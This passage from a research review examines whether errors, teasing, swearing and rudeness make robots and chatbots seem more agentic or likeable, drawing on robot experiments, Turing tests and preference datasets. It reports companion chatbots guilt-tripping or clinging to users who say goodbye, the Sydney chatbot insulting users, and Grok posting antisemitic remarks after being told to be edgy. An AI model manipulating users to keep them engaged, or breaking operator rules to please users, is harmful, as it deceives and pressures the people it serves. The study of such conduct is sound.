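The robot's stretch, which was odd but harmless, also supports this conclusion because it drew no extra talk. But the robot did something odd in every group, so the study could have missed a small effect of surprise on how players described the robot. The swear word result is weak evidence because the groups were so small.

In the experiment by Yasuda and colleagues, emotional reactions to the cheat differed from reactions to the stretch just as clearly the second time as the first. The statistic that measures this difference fell from 19.8 to 10.2 for the curse and from 23.0 to 11.9 for the insult. This may be because the words became less surprising, while each stolen round was a new grievance. However, reacting emotionally to a robot isn't the same as attributing agency to it, and an exact repeat of the same words could even be evidence against a mind. If a scripted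 robot that has sworn once uses the same line again 90% of the time, and a robot with its own goals does so 30% of the time, the second curse divides the odds that the robot has its own goals by three.

So the cheating detector and the negativity bias best explain the rock-paper-scissors result. They explain the queue result poorly, because both predict that a robot should seem more of an agent when it takes a place without waiting and leaves other people worse off. The calculation with clumsy machines explains both results, but it relies on assumptions that nobody has measured. It also implies that the effect depends on what people believe about machines in general. Once users know that companies train chatbots to be cheeky, they will think a script about as likely as anything else to produce a cheeky remark, so the remark will be almost no evidence of a mind.

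### Funny, revealing and still not preferred

A transgression can also amuse people, for reasons that have little to do with minds. According to the benign violation theory, which the psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed in 2010, people laugh when something seems both wrong and all right. It may seem all right because another norm permits it, because they care little about the norm it breaks, or because it feels remote. In one of their experiments, people read about a church that raffled off a car to attract members. Those who didn't go to church were more likely to find this funny, presumably because they cared less about how churches behave.

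This would explain why the swearing and insulting robots amused more players than the cheating one did, since only the cheating took a point away from the player. It also means that the behavior that amuses people most may not be the behavior that makes a robot seem most like an agent. If the rock-paper-scissors results are a guide, a robot seems most like an agent when it gains by making the player lose, which is also when the player has the least reason to be amused.

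Neither effect implies that people will prefer the transgressor. Someone who sees that a system has goals also sees that those goals may conflict with their own. Jones and Harris describe a 1960 experiment by Steiner and Field in which an accomplice argued for racial segregation in front of Northern American students. When he seemed to have chosen that role freely, the students were surer that he believed what he said, and they liked him less. Frazier and colleagues found that people who saw more agency in a robot tended to trust it more, but the robot that broke the norms still scored lower on moral trust (3.25 against 5.07 on a scale from 0 to 7). A rater can also enjoy a joke and still pick the answer that explains the recipe better.

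Who benefits from the rule-breaking may matter more than either effect. In a 2012 follow-up, van Kleef and colleagues found that people were more willing to give power to someone who took coffee without permission if he shared it with them than if he kept it for himself. A chatbot that breaks its operator's rules to give a user what they asked for resembles the person who shared the coffee, while a robot that cheats to win a round against the player resembles the one who kept it.

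## Do people like a robot better when it errs, teases or swears?

A harmless mistake or a playful trick can make a robot more likeable or more fun, but people usually trust it somewhat less afterwards. Swearing makes people laugh, though hardly more than "oops" does. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ratings, so it is only indirect evidence of which of two responses a rater would choose.

### The pratfall effect

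The idea that mistakes are endearing comes from research on people. In Aronson, Willerman and Floyd's *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness* (1966), students listened to a recording of a quiz team candidate, who in some versions spilled coffee on himself. The accident made a brilliant candidate more attractive and a mediocre one less so. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *pratfall effect*, the researchers expected this because a superior person can seem aloof until a blunder makes them look human. By that reasoning, a blunder should help a robot only if people already think it is good at its job.

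Honig and Oron-Gilad's review, *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, lists several experiments in which people enjoyed robots that failed. In one, at the University of Salzburg, a NAO robot interviewed 45 people and then gave them tasks with Lego bricks. It worked perfectly for 24 of them and made eight errors with the other 21. Four errors were technical, such as repeating a word as if stuck in a loop, and four broke social norms, such as interrupting people or telling them to throw three blocks on the floor. People rated the faulty robot as more likeable (4.30 against 3.93 on a five-point scale) and no less intelligent. The difference in likeability was medium-sized (r = 0.30) but only just significant (p = 0.044).

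The experiment supports only part of the pratfall effect, since it did not compare a competent robot with a mediocre one. Each person also encountered both kinds of error, so the results don't show whether the rude interruptions or the stuck words made the robot more likeable. In another experiment in the review, by Ragni and colleagues, people rated the faulty robot worse but enjoyed themselves more with it. Honig and Oron-Gilad warn that the errors in such studies were trivial and mattered little to participants.

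In an experiment discussed in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 people held conversations and made joint decisions with the robot Pepper. Errors lowered people's trust in the robot and their reliance on it, whether or not it used social gestures, according to Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. The expressive version seemed to lose more trust, but that result was exploratory. These findings need not contradict the Salzburg result, because a person can like a clumsy robot and still prefer not to depend on it.

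### Was it the mistake or the manner?

Teasing and lying show intention in a way that mistakes do not, but people may not always distinguish them. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, the researchers' own account, reports that an error looked mechanical when the robot was emotionless, but the same error looked like a social violation when the robot was animated. A lively manner can therefore make an accident seem more like a transgression.

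People can also like a robot's manner rather than its errors. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), 15 of 21 people preferred a robot that communicated expressively to a silent one that was more efficient and made fewer errors. The expressive robot showed regret and seemed aware of its mistake, so the result gives little reason to think that the mistake itself was attractive. The paper adds that people may be reluctant to hurt a humanlike robot's feelings and may even lie to avoid it, so an expressive robot could get better ratings than people think it deserves.

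Playfulness doesn't require a transgression either. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) compared ways for a robot to ask passers-by for help. People liked the robot significantly more when it asked playfully than when it asked in a businesslike way, and they trusted the playful version most. They also found a version with a sad face likeable, but three participants felt it was manipulating them.

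Informality alone may not help. In *Sequential model based on human cognitive processing to robot acceptance*, people were more eager to interact again with a polite robot than with a casual one after a minor failure. But politeness has limits, and *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* cites earlier research in which errors reduced trust and affected people's willingness to use the robot again.

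### Swearing after a mistake

The best test of swearing separates its effect from the effects of the error and of speaking at all. In *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025) used a one-armed wheeled robot that bumped a table, knocked over a cup or dropped a pen, then said nothing, made a mild exclamation such as "Oops", or swore. Two groups watched videos of all three reactions. People in a third group each saw only one reaction, in person, after the robot bumped into a table while handing out gift bags on a university campus.

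| Outcome | 76 students, online | 98 US adults, online | 52 people, in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Mild exclamation highest, then swearing, then silence | Mild exclamation highest; swearing no better than silence | No significant difference in friendliness |
| Humour | Swearing highest, then mild exclamation, then silence | Both above silence | Both above silence |
| Closeness | Swearing highest, then mild exclamation, then silence | Both above silence | Both more relatable than silence |
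| Discomfort | Highest for swearing | Highest for swearing | No significant difference |

One swear word, a curse with a religious meaning, accounted for much of the students' lower opinion of the swearing robot. The robot said it when it bumped the table, and some participants objected. After Shippy and colleagues left out that scene, the students liked the swearing robot as much as the one that said "Oops" or "Ah drat!". Leaving it out changed nothing among the other adults.

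When the robot said "damn it" in person, its average score for funniness was 4.3 out of 5, the same as when it said "oops". The silent robot scored 3.2. About 76% of people laughed at the swearing, 71% at "oops" and 17% at the silent robot. With only 17 or 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between swearing and "oops".

Shippy and colleagues suggest that cursing could be a quick way to build rapport. Their own comparison gives little support for that, because a mild exclamation brought nearly all the same benefits and, online, caused less discomfort. Individual tastes differed strongly, which the averages don't show. One person found the swearing robot "quite human-like and very funny", while another said, "I actually didn't like it and I am a swearer".

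### Insults aimed at the player

*A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (Roth, Reig and colleagues, 2019) studied a robot that praised or insulted its opponents. Forty people played 35 rounds of a game against the robot, Pepper, choosing in each round which of eight gates to attack. Every gate had a reward, a penalty and a stated chance of being guarded. Pepper told half of the players things like "you are a great player" and told the other half that they were terrible, regardless of how well they were playing.

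People who heard the insults liked the activity less (p = 0.008) and felt less happy afterwards (p = 0.037). They also saw the robot as less cheerful and optimistic. They played slightly worse, choosing the gates with better expected payoffs less consistently. On a measure of this consistency, where zero means choosing at random, the insulted players scored 0.51 and the encouraged ones 0.58. If a player had just two gates to choose from, and one was worth a point more on average, these scores imply picking the better gate about 62% of the time after insults and 64% after encouragement. Still, 16 of the 20 insulted players won, compared with 15 of the 20 encouraged ones.

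Like the small Spanish experiment with a rude robot, this one had no neutral version for comparison, so the results could reflect the benefit of praise as much as the harm of insults. Some people also excused the robot. One player disliked what it said but didn't blame it, because someone had programmed it that way.

People may like teasing more when it is plainly friendly. *Brand Teasing* (2024), a paper on companies teasing their customers, proposes that a friendly tease creates more engagement and connection than a joke because it makes the brand seem like a pleasant person. A hostile tease also makes the brand seem human, but unpleasant, which should cancel the advantage. If the same is true of robots, a hostile tease could lead people to attribute more agency to a robot and still like it less.

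### Tricks that end well, and cheating as a gift

Turkish ice cream sellers often tease customers by offering a cone and pulling it away at the last moment. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that does the same with a mock ice cream. Ninety people, who had not been warned about any tricks, each took a cone from the robot twice. One time it handed over the cone directly, and the other time it first made five evasive moves, such as bouncing the cone from side to side or twisting it away from the person's hand.

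The tricks had large effects, raising pleasure and engagement but lowering perceived reliability and safety. They accounted for 45% of the variation in pleasure that nothing else in the analysis explained, 42% for engagement, and 50% each for perceived reliability and safety. People also saw the teasing robot as less ethical, less transparent and less benevolent, though slightly more competent.

Part of the drop in trust is justified, because a robot that keeps pulling the cone away is less reliable at handing it over. But unreliability can't explain why people also thought the robot less benevolent. Missing out on the cone doesn't explain the drop in perceived safety either, since people who got it felt no safer than those who didn't. People would probably choose the teasing robot if asked which handover was more fun, and the other robot if asked which one to trust.

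A robot can also break the rules to benefit its opponent. Sandoval, Brandstetter and Bartneck (2016), in *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?*, had 60 people play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a NAO robot for 50 cents a win. With half of them, the robot sometimes changed its hand so that it would lose. Afterwards it asked everyone to help with the dull task of describing pictures for its database.

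Players liked the robot that cheated in their favour slightly more than the honest robot (4.41 against 4.21 on a five-point scale, p = 0.044), but they described fewer pictures for it, 5.5 on average compared with 10.1. The gap came from games in which the robot asked directly, "I need your help later". In those games, players it had cheated for described 3.7 pictures, while those who had played the honest robot described 13. When the robot only hinted, cheating made hardly any difference. So people can like a robot for a favour and still be less willing to return it, perhaps because an open request makes the favour look like a bribe.

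### What decides whether liking rises

In the experiments where people liked misbehaving robots, the misbehaviour did them little or no harm. The Lego tasks had no prize, the ice cream was fake, and the rock-paper-scissors robot gave money away. None of these experiments tested a medical or safety-critical task. Kim and colleagues expect that the loss of trust would outweigh the fun in healthcare or transport. That is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it.

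People tolerate a robot that curses its own clumsiness more readily than one that belittles them. A robot can also annoy people without insulting them, by competing too hard. NTNU's *Participants became annoyed when Pepper the robot became too competitive* describes an experiment with physical games in which this happened. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Can Pepper the robot be a good playmate?* (2026), the researcher Yavuz Inal says robots can be good playmates only if their behaviour makes sense to people.

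The severity of the error also changes the outcome. The encyclopedia article on the pratfall effect cites research by Mettee and Wilkins in which the seriousness of a person's blunder strongly affected how attractive they seemed afterwards. For robots, *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (Kim, Cha and Jo, 2026) describes an experiment, not yet run, to test whether a joking apology restores more trust than an ordinary one after a small error but loses that advantage, or even backfires, after a serious one.

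Repeated transgressions probably make people like a robot less, although the evidence is mostly about trust. A World Economic Forum article, *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023), describes a study in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust in a robot after three mistakes. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot's obviously deceptive movements stopped fooling people once they got used to them, and others in which players became more suspicious as a game went on. In the ice cream experiment, doubling the length of the tricks made no significant difference to any rating, but each person met the teasing robot only once. None of these studies of liking lasted long enough to show whether people tire of a joke that pleased them at first.

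Young people seem more tolerant. In *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild*, teenagers laughed when a clumsy operator made a robot say "Wow" four times in a row, and one said that being hard to control made another robot seem "a little bit real". Shippy's students, with an average age of 20, were also kinder to the swearing robot than the other adults, who averaged 39. However, age wasn't the only difference between the two groups, since the students took part for course credit and the others for money.

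The effect of culture is largely untested. Shippy and colleagues expect swearing robots to do best in countries where swearing is most acceptable, including Britain and Australia, but all their participants were in the United States.

### How closely liking follows attributed agency

Most of these experiments measured how humanlike a robot seemed, which is related to attributed agency but isn't the same thing. People often liked a robot more without finding it more humanlike. In Salzburg, they liked the faulty robot more than the perfect one but rated it less humanlike (1.97 against 2.33), although that difference was not significant. Sandoval's players liked the robot that let them win but did not find it significantly more humanlike, alive or intelligent, though one said that changing its answers made the robot "seem more conscious". In Roth's experiment, insults made the game less enjoyable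 but did not affect how humanlike Pepper seemed overall.

In Shippy's online studies, a robot seemed more humanlike and more likeable when it made a mild exclamation than when it stayed silent. Replacing the exclamation with a swear word made no significant difference to humanlikeness but made the robot less likeable, at least in the general adult sample.

Seeing a robot as an agent may be more closely linked to finding it amusing than to liking it. Esposito and colleagues cite two experiments in which a robot's deceptive movements during games entertained players and led them to think it had intentions of its own, such as winning.

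When a robot cheats to win at rock-paper-scissors, people attribute more agency to it but see it as less fair. When it cheats to lose, they like it slightly more but don't attribute extra agency to it. In this game at least, people's opinion of the robot seems to depend more on who gains from the cheating than on how much agency they attribute to the robot.

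## Do chatbot users prefer a cheeky or rude chatbot?

A chatbot that uses slang passes for a person more easily than one that writes like an assistant, and a few cases suggest that rudeness can help too. There is much less evidence that people prefer a cheeky chatbot when they know it's a chatbot. Some companion chatbots keep users typing by guilt-tripping them or refusing to let them go, but most of the users who keep typing are still trying to leave.

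### An abusive program from 1989

In 1987 Mark Humphrys, a computer science student in Dublin, wrote his own version of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitates a sympathetic psychotherapist. ELIZA looks for key words and turns the user's statements back into questions without understanding them. *How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008) describes how his version used the same method but swore, pried into people's sex lives and answered "yes" with "i dont believe it". It also occasionally complimented the user, which made it seem moody.

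In February 1989 Humphrys put the program, by then called MGonz, on a university network to answer his messages while he was away. Strangers who wrote to him had no reason to expect a machine. Several gave up after a line or two, but on 2 May a user at Drake University in Iowa stayed for an hour and a half, boasting, defending himself and returning the abuse. He noticed that the replies were repetitive and complained that they sounded like a robot's, but he thought Humphrys had assigned stock phrases to keys.

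Rudeness suits a program that has no memory, because people find it strange when a friendly speaker ignores what they have just said but put it down to hostility when a rude one does. Insults also gave the man something to answer, so he mostly kept the conversation going himself. Luck helped as well. The program brought up sex because the word "there" happened to match its list of sex words, and it made a stray remark about Paris just as he was growing suspicious.

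Humphrys picked out this conversation because it was remarkable, so it can't show how often an abusive chatbot fools people. It does show that someone can talk to a program at length without enjoying it, since the man ended up furious. The students who tried the program before it went online are more like raters, because they knew they were talking to a program. Humphrys says they preferred its replies to the therapist program's bland ones, but he gives no numbers, and a program that keeps asking how you feel is a weak comparison.

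### What makes judges pick the machine

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with 284 students and paid online participants. Some models got only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave them practical information such as recent news. Others also got a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

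Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of its games when it used the persona and in 36% when it didn't. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the rates were 56% with the persona and 38% without. When Jones and Bergen repeated the test with longer, 15-minute games, judges picked GPT-5 with the same persona in 59% of its games and LLaMa with the persona again in 56%.

This is a large effect. If the Bradley-Terry formula applied here, judges comparing GPT-4.5 with and without the persona would pick the persona version as the human about 83% of the time. But the prompt combined youth, shyness, internet culture and slang, so the result doesn't show how much the slang contributed, and Jones and Bergen don't mention rudeness when they describe the persona. They chose this prompt because it did best of five in an earlier trial, so a typical persona would probably help less.

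The judges' explanations suggest that style mattered a good deal. Linguistic style made up 27% of their reasons and the flow of the conversation 23%, while few mentioned knowledge or reasoning. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that in an earlier test of GPT-4, judges attributed 35% of their decisions to linguistic style and 27% to social and emotional traits. But people don't always know why they made a decision, and some of Jones and Bergen's judges wrote only that they could "just tell".

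The best evidence about rudeness comes from ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen included to check that judges were paying attention. Judges took it for a human in 23% of its five-minute games, about as often as the vastly more capable GPT-4o with the minimal prompt (21%). Some of these judges explained that ELIZA had been sarcastic, or wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA was running its ordinary therapist script, which was not written to be rude, but its evasive questions apparently came across as attitude.

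Jones and Bergen conclude that judges compare each partner with their own ideas of how people and AI systems behave. By that reasoning, rudeness suggests a person mainly because people expect chatbots to be polite. Some judges asked their partners to say something taboo, a test that helps only if AI systems are more likely to refuse. Judges still picked the real person in more than three-quarters of ELIZA's games, so its manner did not persuade most of them.

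Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect as bad manners. One judge chose a partner because it made an error, which made it "feel more human". In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an article about the study, Bergen says the models won because they made mistakes the way a person would. Some of the apparent appeal of transgressions may therefore come from imperfection in general, as in the pratfall experiments.

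### When slang misleads

If slang suggests a person only because people think chatbots can't use it, it should stop being a useful clue once chatbots can. It failed badly as a clue in Finland in May 2026. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 people each question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, then decide which was human. The researchers expected Finnish to be hard for the model, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

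In 23 of the individual rounds, judges said they had recognised the human by the colloquial language. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. One judge asked the partners what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The machine's answer left out a comma and used a spoken form of a verb, and the judge took both as signs of a person. The human wrote in tidy sentences about exercise and Bitcoin.

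ChatGPT 5.2 had an advantage here, because its instructions told it to write casually while the human participants could write as they liked. The model supplied these instructions itself when Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment and asked for a suitable prompt. It proposed a young adult who writes in incomplete sentences, forgets details, uses light humour or sarcasm and avoids "continual friendly validation". It could therefore work out what seeming human takes, which Bergen had suggested models might be worse at than seeming human itself. Its prompt was close to the one the American researchers had written.

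It is unclear whether experience with chatbots helps people avoid this mistake. *Identity from the Outside* cites earlier results in which judges familiar with language models did better, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how often people used chatbots. Accuracy also varies with the set-up. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a chatbot with a persona. Players were right 68% of the time overall and 60% when their partner was a bot. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogue, human judges were 73% accurate.

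All these tests bear on the first claim, that a transgression makes a system seem more like a person. They provide little support for the second, that raters choose whichever response seems to show more agency. A judge trying to identify the human may pick a partner because it doesn't know the answer, while a rater who wants the answer would mark down a response for the same reason. Raters also usually know that both responses come from machines, so slang can at most make one machine seem to have more personality than the other.

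### When people know it is a machine

Personality matters to people who know they are using a chatbot. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 395 participants in which changing a conversational system's personality significantly affected people's satisfaction, their intention to keep using it, and their sense that somebody was there. The hypothesis about transgressions depends on an effect like this. But kindness and conscientiousness are also personality traits, so the result is no reason by itself to expect people to prefer a cheeky chatbot.

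People do seem to see bad behaviour as part of a chatbot's personality. Dregger and colleagues describe an earlier model of chatbot personality, based on experiments and customer reviews, whose ten dimensions include "confrontational", "dysfunctional" and "unstable" as well as "approachable" and "serviceable". People may well think a confrontational chatbot has a personality and still prefer an approachable one. Experts Dregger had consulted considered humour and honesty highly relevant to machines, although neither is among the five traits in the standard model of human personality. A joking bluff would score well for humour and badly for honesty, so a rater who valued both could like or dislike it.

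Researchers can't simply use a human personality test to find out whether a chatbot that teases has "more personality" than one that doesn't. When Dregger and colleagues used a standard human personality questionnaire in their third experiment, the answers were unreliable and did not form an interpretable pattern. Agreeableness and conscientiousness carried over to machines in part, but extraversion did not appear as a separate trait.

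Dregger and colleagues also criticise earlier experiments for lacking a control group. The experiments with robots that either praised or insulted their opponents had the same weakness.

The case for polite or plain chatbots is at least as strong. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig's team, users sent more messages to a warm, informal chatbot that insulted no one, while users in *HumT DumT* tended to prefer a plainer, less human-like style. These results differ, but neither gives a developer a reason to add rudeness. Users might still like it, because neither study compared a friendly chatbot with an otherwise identical one that teased.

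### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many earn money from subscriptions, advertising or extra features, so they have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues held 200 short conversations on each of six apps and ended each one with a goodbye to see how the chatbot would respond. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

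On three of the apps, the researchers chose characters at random from the popular ones shown on the screen. Being pushy when a user says goodbye evidently doesn't stop a character from becoming popular. But the audit didn't compare pushy characters with polite ones, so it can't show that pushiness helps.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five lines taken from the audit, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange that ended with one of the same five lines or a neutral reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. The table covers both experiments.

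| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (out of 100) | Intention to criticise the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in a stage direction, and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
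| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Begs, saying it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

The most effective reply, a hint that the chatbot had something more to say, was also the least rude. It kept people for about a minute and a half and did not make readers significantly more inclined to quit the app or criticise it. Grabbing the user's arm is much more clearly rude. It brought nearly seven times as many messages as an ordinary farewell but also produced the strongest wish to quit. A company choosing between these two replies by message count would pick the hint, so choosing by even a crude measure of engagement doesn't necessarily lead to the worst behaviour.

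Curiosity and anger kept people chatting in different ways. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100, while enjoyment hardly changed. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five lines, but not why they spent more time chatting, which fits a short burst of complaint. The hint's effect was no different whether people had talked to the chatbot for five minutes or fifteen beforehand, so it didn't depend on their having grown attached to it.

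De Freitas and colleagues then read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to one of the five lines. In 75% of them, the user repeated that they were leaving. Only about 4% responded playfully. If users had taken the clinginess as cheek, more of them would probably have joined in. After the arm-grabbing line, a third reacted negatively, with replies such as "weirdo..." or "Are you threatening me?"

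Some people may have kept talking because they attributed agency to the chatbot. Across the five lines, 43% of those who went on chatting replied politely, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later, as though it had feelings to hurt. De Freitas and colleagues put this down to the norms of human conversation, which people may follow out of habit even with a machine. Either way, sending an extra message to avoid giving offence doesn't show that a user likes the chatbot.

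These experiments exaggerate how often such a reply would matter. Participants had to say goodbye, but only 12% to 23% of the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined contained a farewell. The share was higher in long conversations. The researchers also measured intentions to quit among people who had only read an exchange. They did not follow users for weeks to see whether those who had stayed longer that day came back less often.

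### Sydney and Grok

In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot, known internally as Sydney, argued with users, insulted some of them, and told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said in a blog post on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke replies outside the tone it had designed, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The company soon limited sessions to five exchanges, then relaxed the limit slightly after many users asked for longer chats.

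Some users were fond of Sydney and wanted it back, while others found it alarming. Neither reaction shows what a typical rater would choose, because the conversations that spread were the strangest ones, and users may have wanted longer chats for ordinary searches. Microsoft reported that 71% of first-week ratings of its AI-powered answers were thumbs up, but that figure covered answers of every kind. Nobody asked the same people to choose between a polite and a rude reply to the same question.

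In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, which goes far beyond a small transgression. xAI apologised and blamed a change, active for 16 hours, to the code around the model. The change added instructions telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to engage the user.

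xAI assumed that bluntness and a human manner would make Grok engaging, and it wrote the instructions on that basis. The incident can't show whether users agreed. xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, so its account gives no reason to think that raters rewarded such posts during training.

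## Do preference datasets reward jokes, informality and forbidden content?

Public preference datasets offer better evidence than the stories of Sydney and Grok because they hold hundreds of thousands of choices between two replies to the same prompt, and some of those replies contain jokes, swearing or forbidden content. The choices show no general preference for misbehaviour. Replies with jokes or slang tend to win on LMArena and Reddit but lose in two other well-known datasets. Replies with forbidden content win by a wide margin on LMArena, where users have usually asked for it.

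### From two replies to a win rate

Movva and colleagues first used an algorithm to look for differences between responses. Having a language model count jokes, for example, would have found only features the researchers had already thought of. They ran the algorithm separately on seven datasets, after removing maths, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness alone might decide those choices.

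Their method first turns each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one reply's embedding from the other's captures how the two differ, but a person can't interpret the resulting numbers. So the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four per pair. Because of this limit, each feature tends to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as slang or a refusal. A positive value means the first reply shows more of the feature, and a negative value means the second does.

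GPT-5 then names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is strong and describing the difference between the replies in a short phrase, such as "uses informal or slang language". A smaller model checks the phrase on 300 other pairs by marking which reply, if either, fits it better. The researchers keep a feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

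Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

P(first reply chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γd)))

Here z is the value of the feature, d is the difference in word count between the replies, and fitting the formula to the recorded choices gives α, β and γ. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Without the term γd, a preference for longer replies could be mistaken for a dislike of one-line jokes.

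Each published effect is the difference between a reply's predicted win rate when it shows more of a feature than its rival and its predicted win rate when it shows less. These two rates add up to about 100%, because one reply's win is the other's loss. A drop of 31 points therefore means that the reply with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the reply with less wins about 65.5%, not that the win rate falls from 50% to 19%.

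The features explain raters' choices much better in some datasets than in others. They achieve 93% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Most of what influenced the HH-RLHF annotators therefore remains unexplained.

### Where jokes and slang win

On Reddit, a joke or one-liner in place of detailed guidance raises a comment's win rate by 3 points, and informal language or slang raises it by 7. These effects are small, equivalent to winning 51.5% and 53.5% of the time, or to 0.06 and 0.14 units of reward. Both are less than the 0.20 units in the cheeky egg recipe example. A curt, dismissive quip with no practical advice lowers the win rate by 3 points.

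The Reddit data also differ from the rest because people wrote the comments. Movva and colleagues count a comment as preferred if it has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other comment in the pair. Readers already assume that a person wrote each comment, so a joke is unlikely to win by showing that its author has a mind. Jokes more likely succeed there because readers find them funny.

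Features found in one dataset may not exist in another, so the researchers also drew up a common list and had GPT-5-mini mark which reply in each of 10,000 random pairs per dataset showed each feature more. Giving a flippant joke instead of substantive advice raised a reply's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone. In PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries discussed mostly contentious or personal topics with chatbots, a dislike of that tone was the largest effect.

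The most direct evidence on swearing comes from HH-RLHF, where a neutral tone without profanity raised a reply's win rate by 14 points. A reply with that tone would beat one without it about 57% of the time. Profanity may have been mixed with hostility in the other replies, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of swearing, but it doesn't support the idea that raters reward it.

### The same question with a fixed list of traits

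In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) started with a list of 40 traits, including humour, casual language and offensiveness, an approach that Movva's team avoided. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label which reply in each pair showed a trait more, with "both" and "neither" as further options.

They then compared these answers with people's choices. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picked one reply as showing the trait more. Cohen's kappa measures how much these picks agree with the human choices beyond chance. Chance agreement is one half, so kappa is twice the win rate minus one. Multiplying kappa by relevance gives their main measure, strength, which runs from −1 to 1.

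Strength measures how much a trait matters across a whole dataset, so a rare trait can have a low strength even if the reply that shows it usually wins. In 10,000 LMArena conversations from the summer of 2024, one reply was more offensive than the other in only 70 pairs. The more offensive reply won about 87% of those pairs, but the trait's strength was just 0.005. One reply had more structured formatting in 7,082 pairs, and that trait had a strength of 0.17 even though the more structured reply won only about 62% of the time.

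The table shows the kappa values converted into win rates, with relevance in brackets. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,000 pairs with prompts from several earlier collections. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair, but the figures here are for the human judges.

| Reply that | LMArena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses more humour | 69% (5%) | 73% (2%) | 42% (1%) |
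| Uses more casual language | 60% (12%) | 60% (7%) | 35% (17%) |
| Uses more formal language | 53% (46%) | 62% (37%) | 65% (59%) |
| Is more offensive | 87% (1%) | 15% (1%) | 29% (2%) |
| Includes inappropriate language | 85% (1%) | 13% (under 1%) | 27% (1%) |
| Refuses to answer | 13% (7%) | 59% (5%) | 34% (16%) |

The LMArena and PRISM results on casual language agree with Movva's. MultiPref's raters liked humour at least as much as LMArena's voters did but rejected nearly all the offensive replies, so a developer can't infer a preference for offensive content from a preference for humour, or the reverse.

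The results for the rarest traits come from very few pairs. Humour applied to roughly 200 MultiPref pairs, and the result for humour in PRISM could easily be chance. In the MultiPref column, casual and formal replies both win about 60% of the time, which is possible because Gemini found the two traits relevant in different pairs. Findeis and colleagues don't hold length constant, so a formal reply may win because it is longer.

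### Voters who get what they asked for

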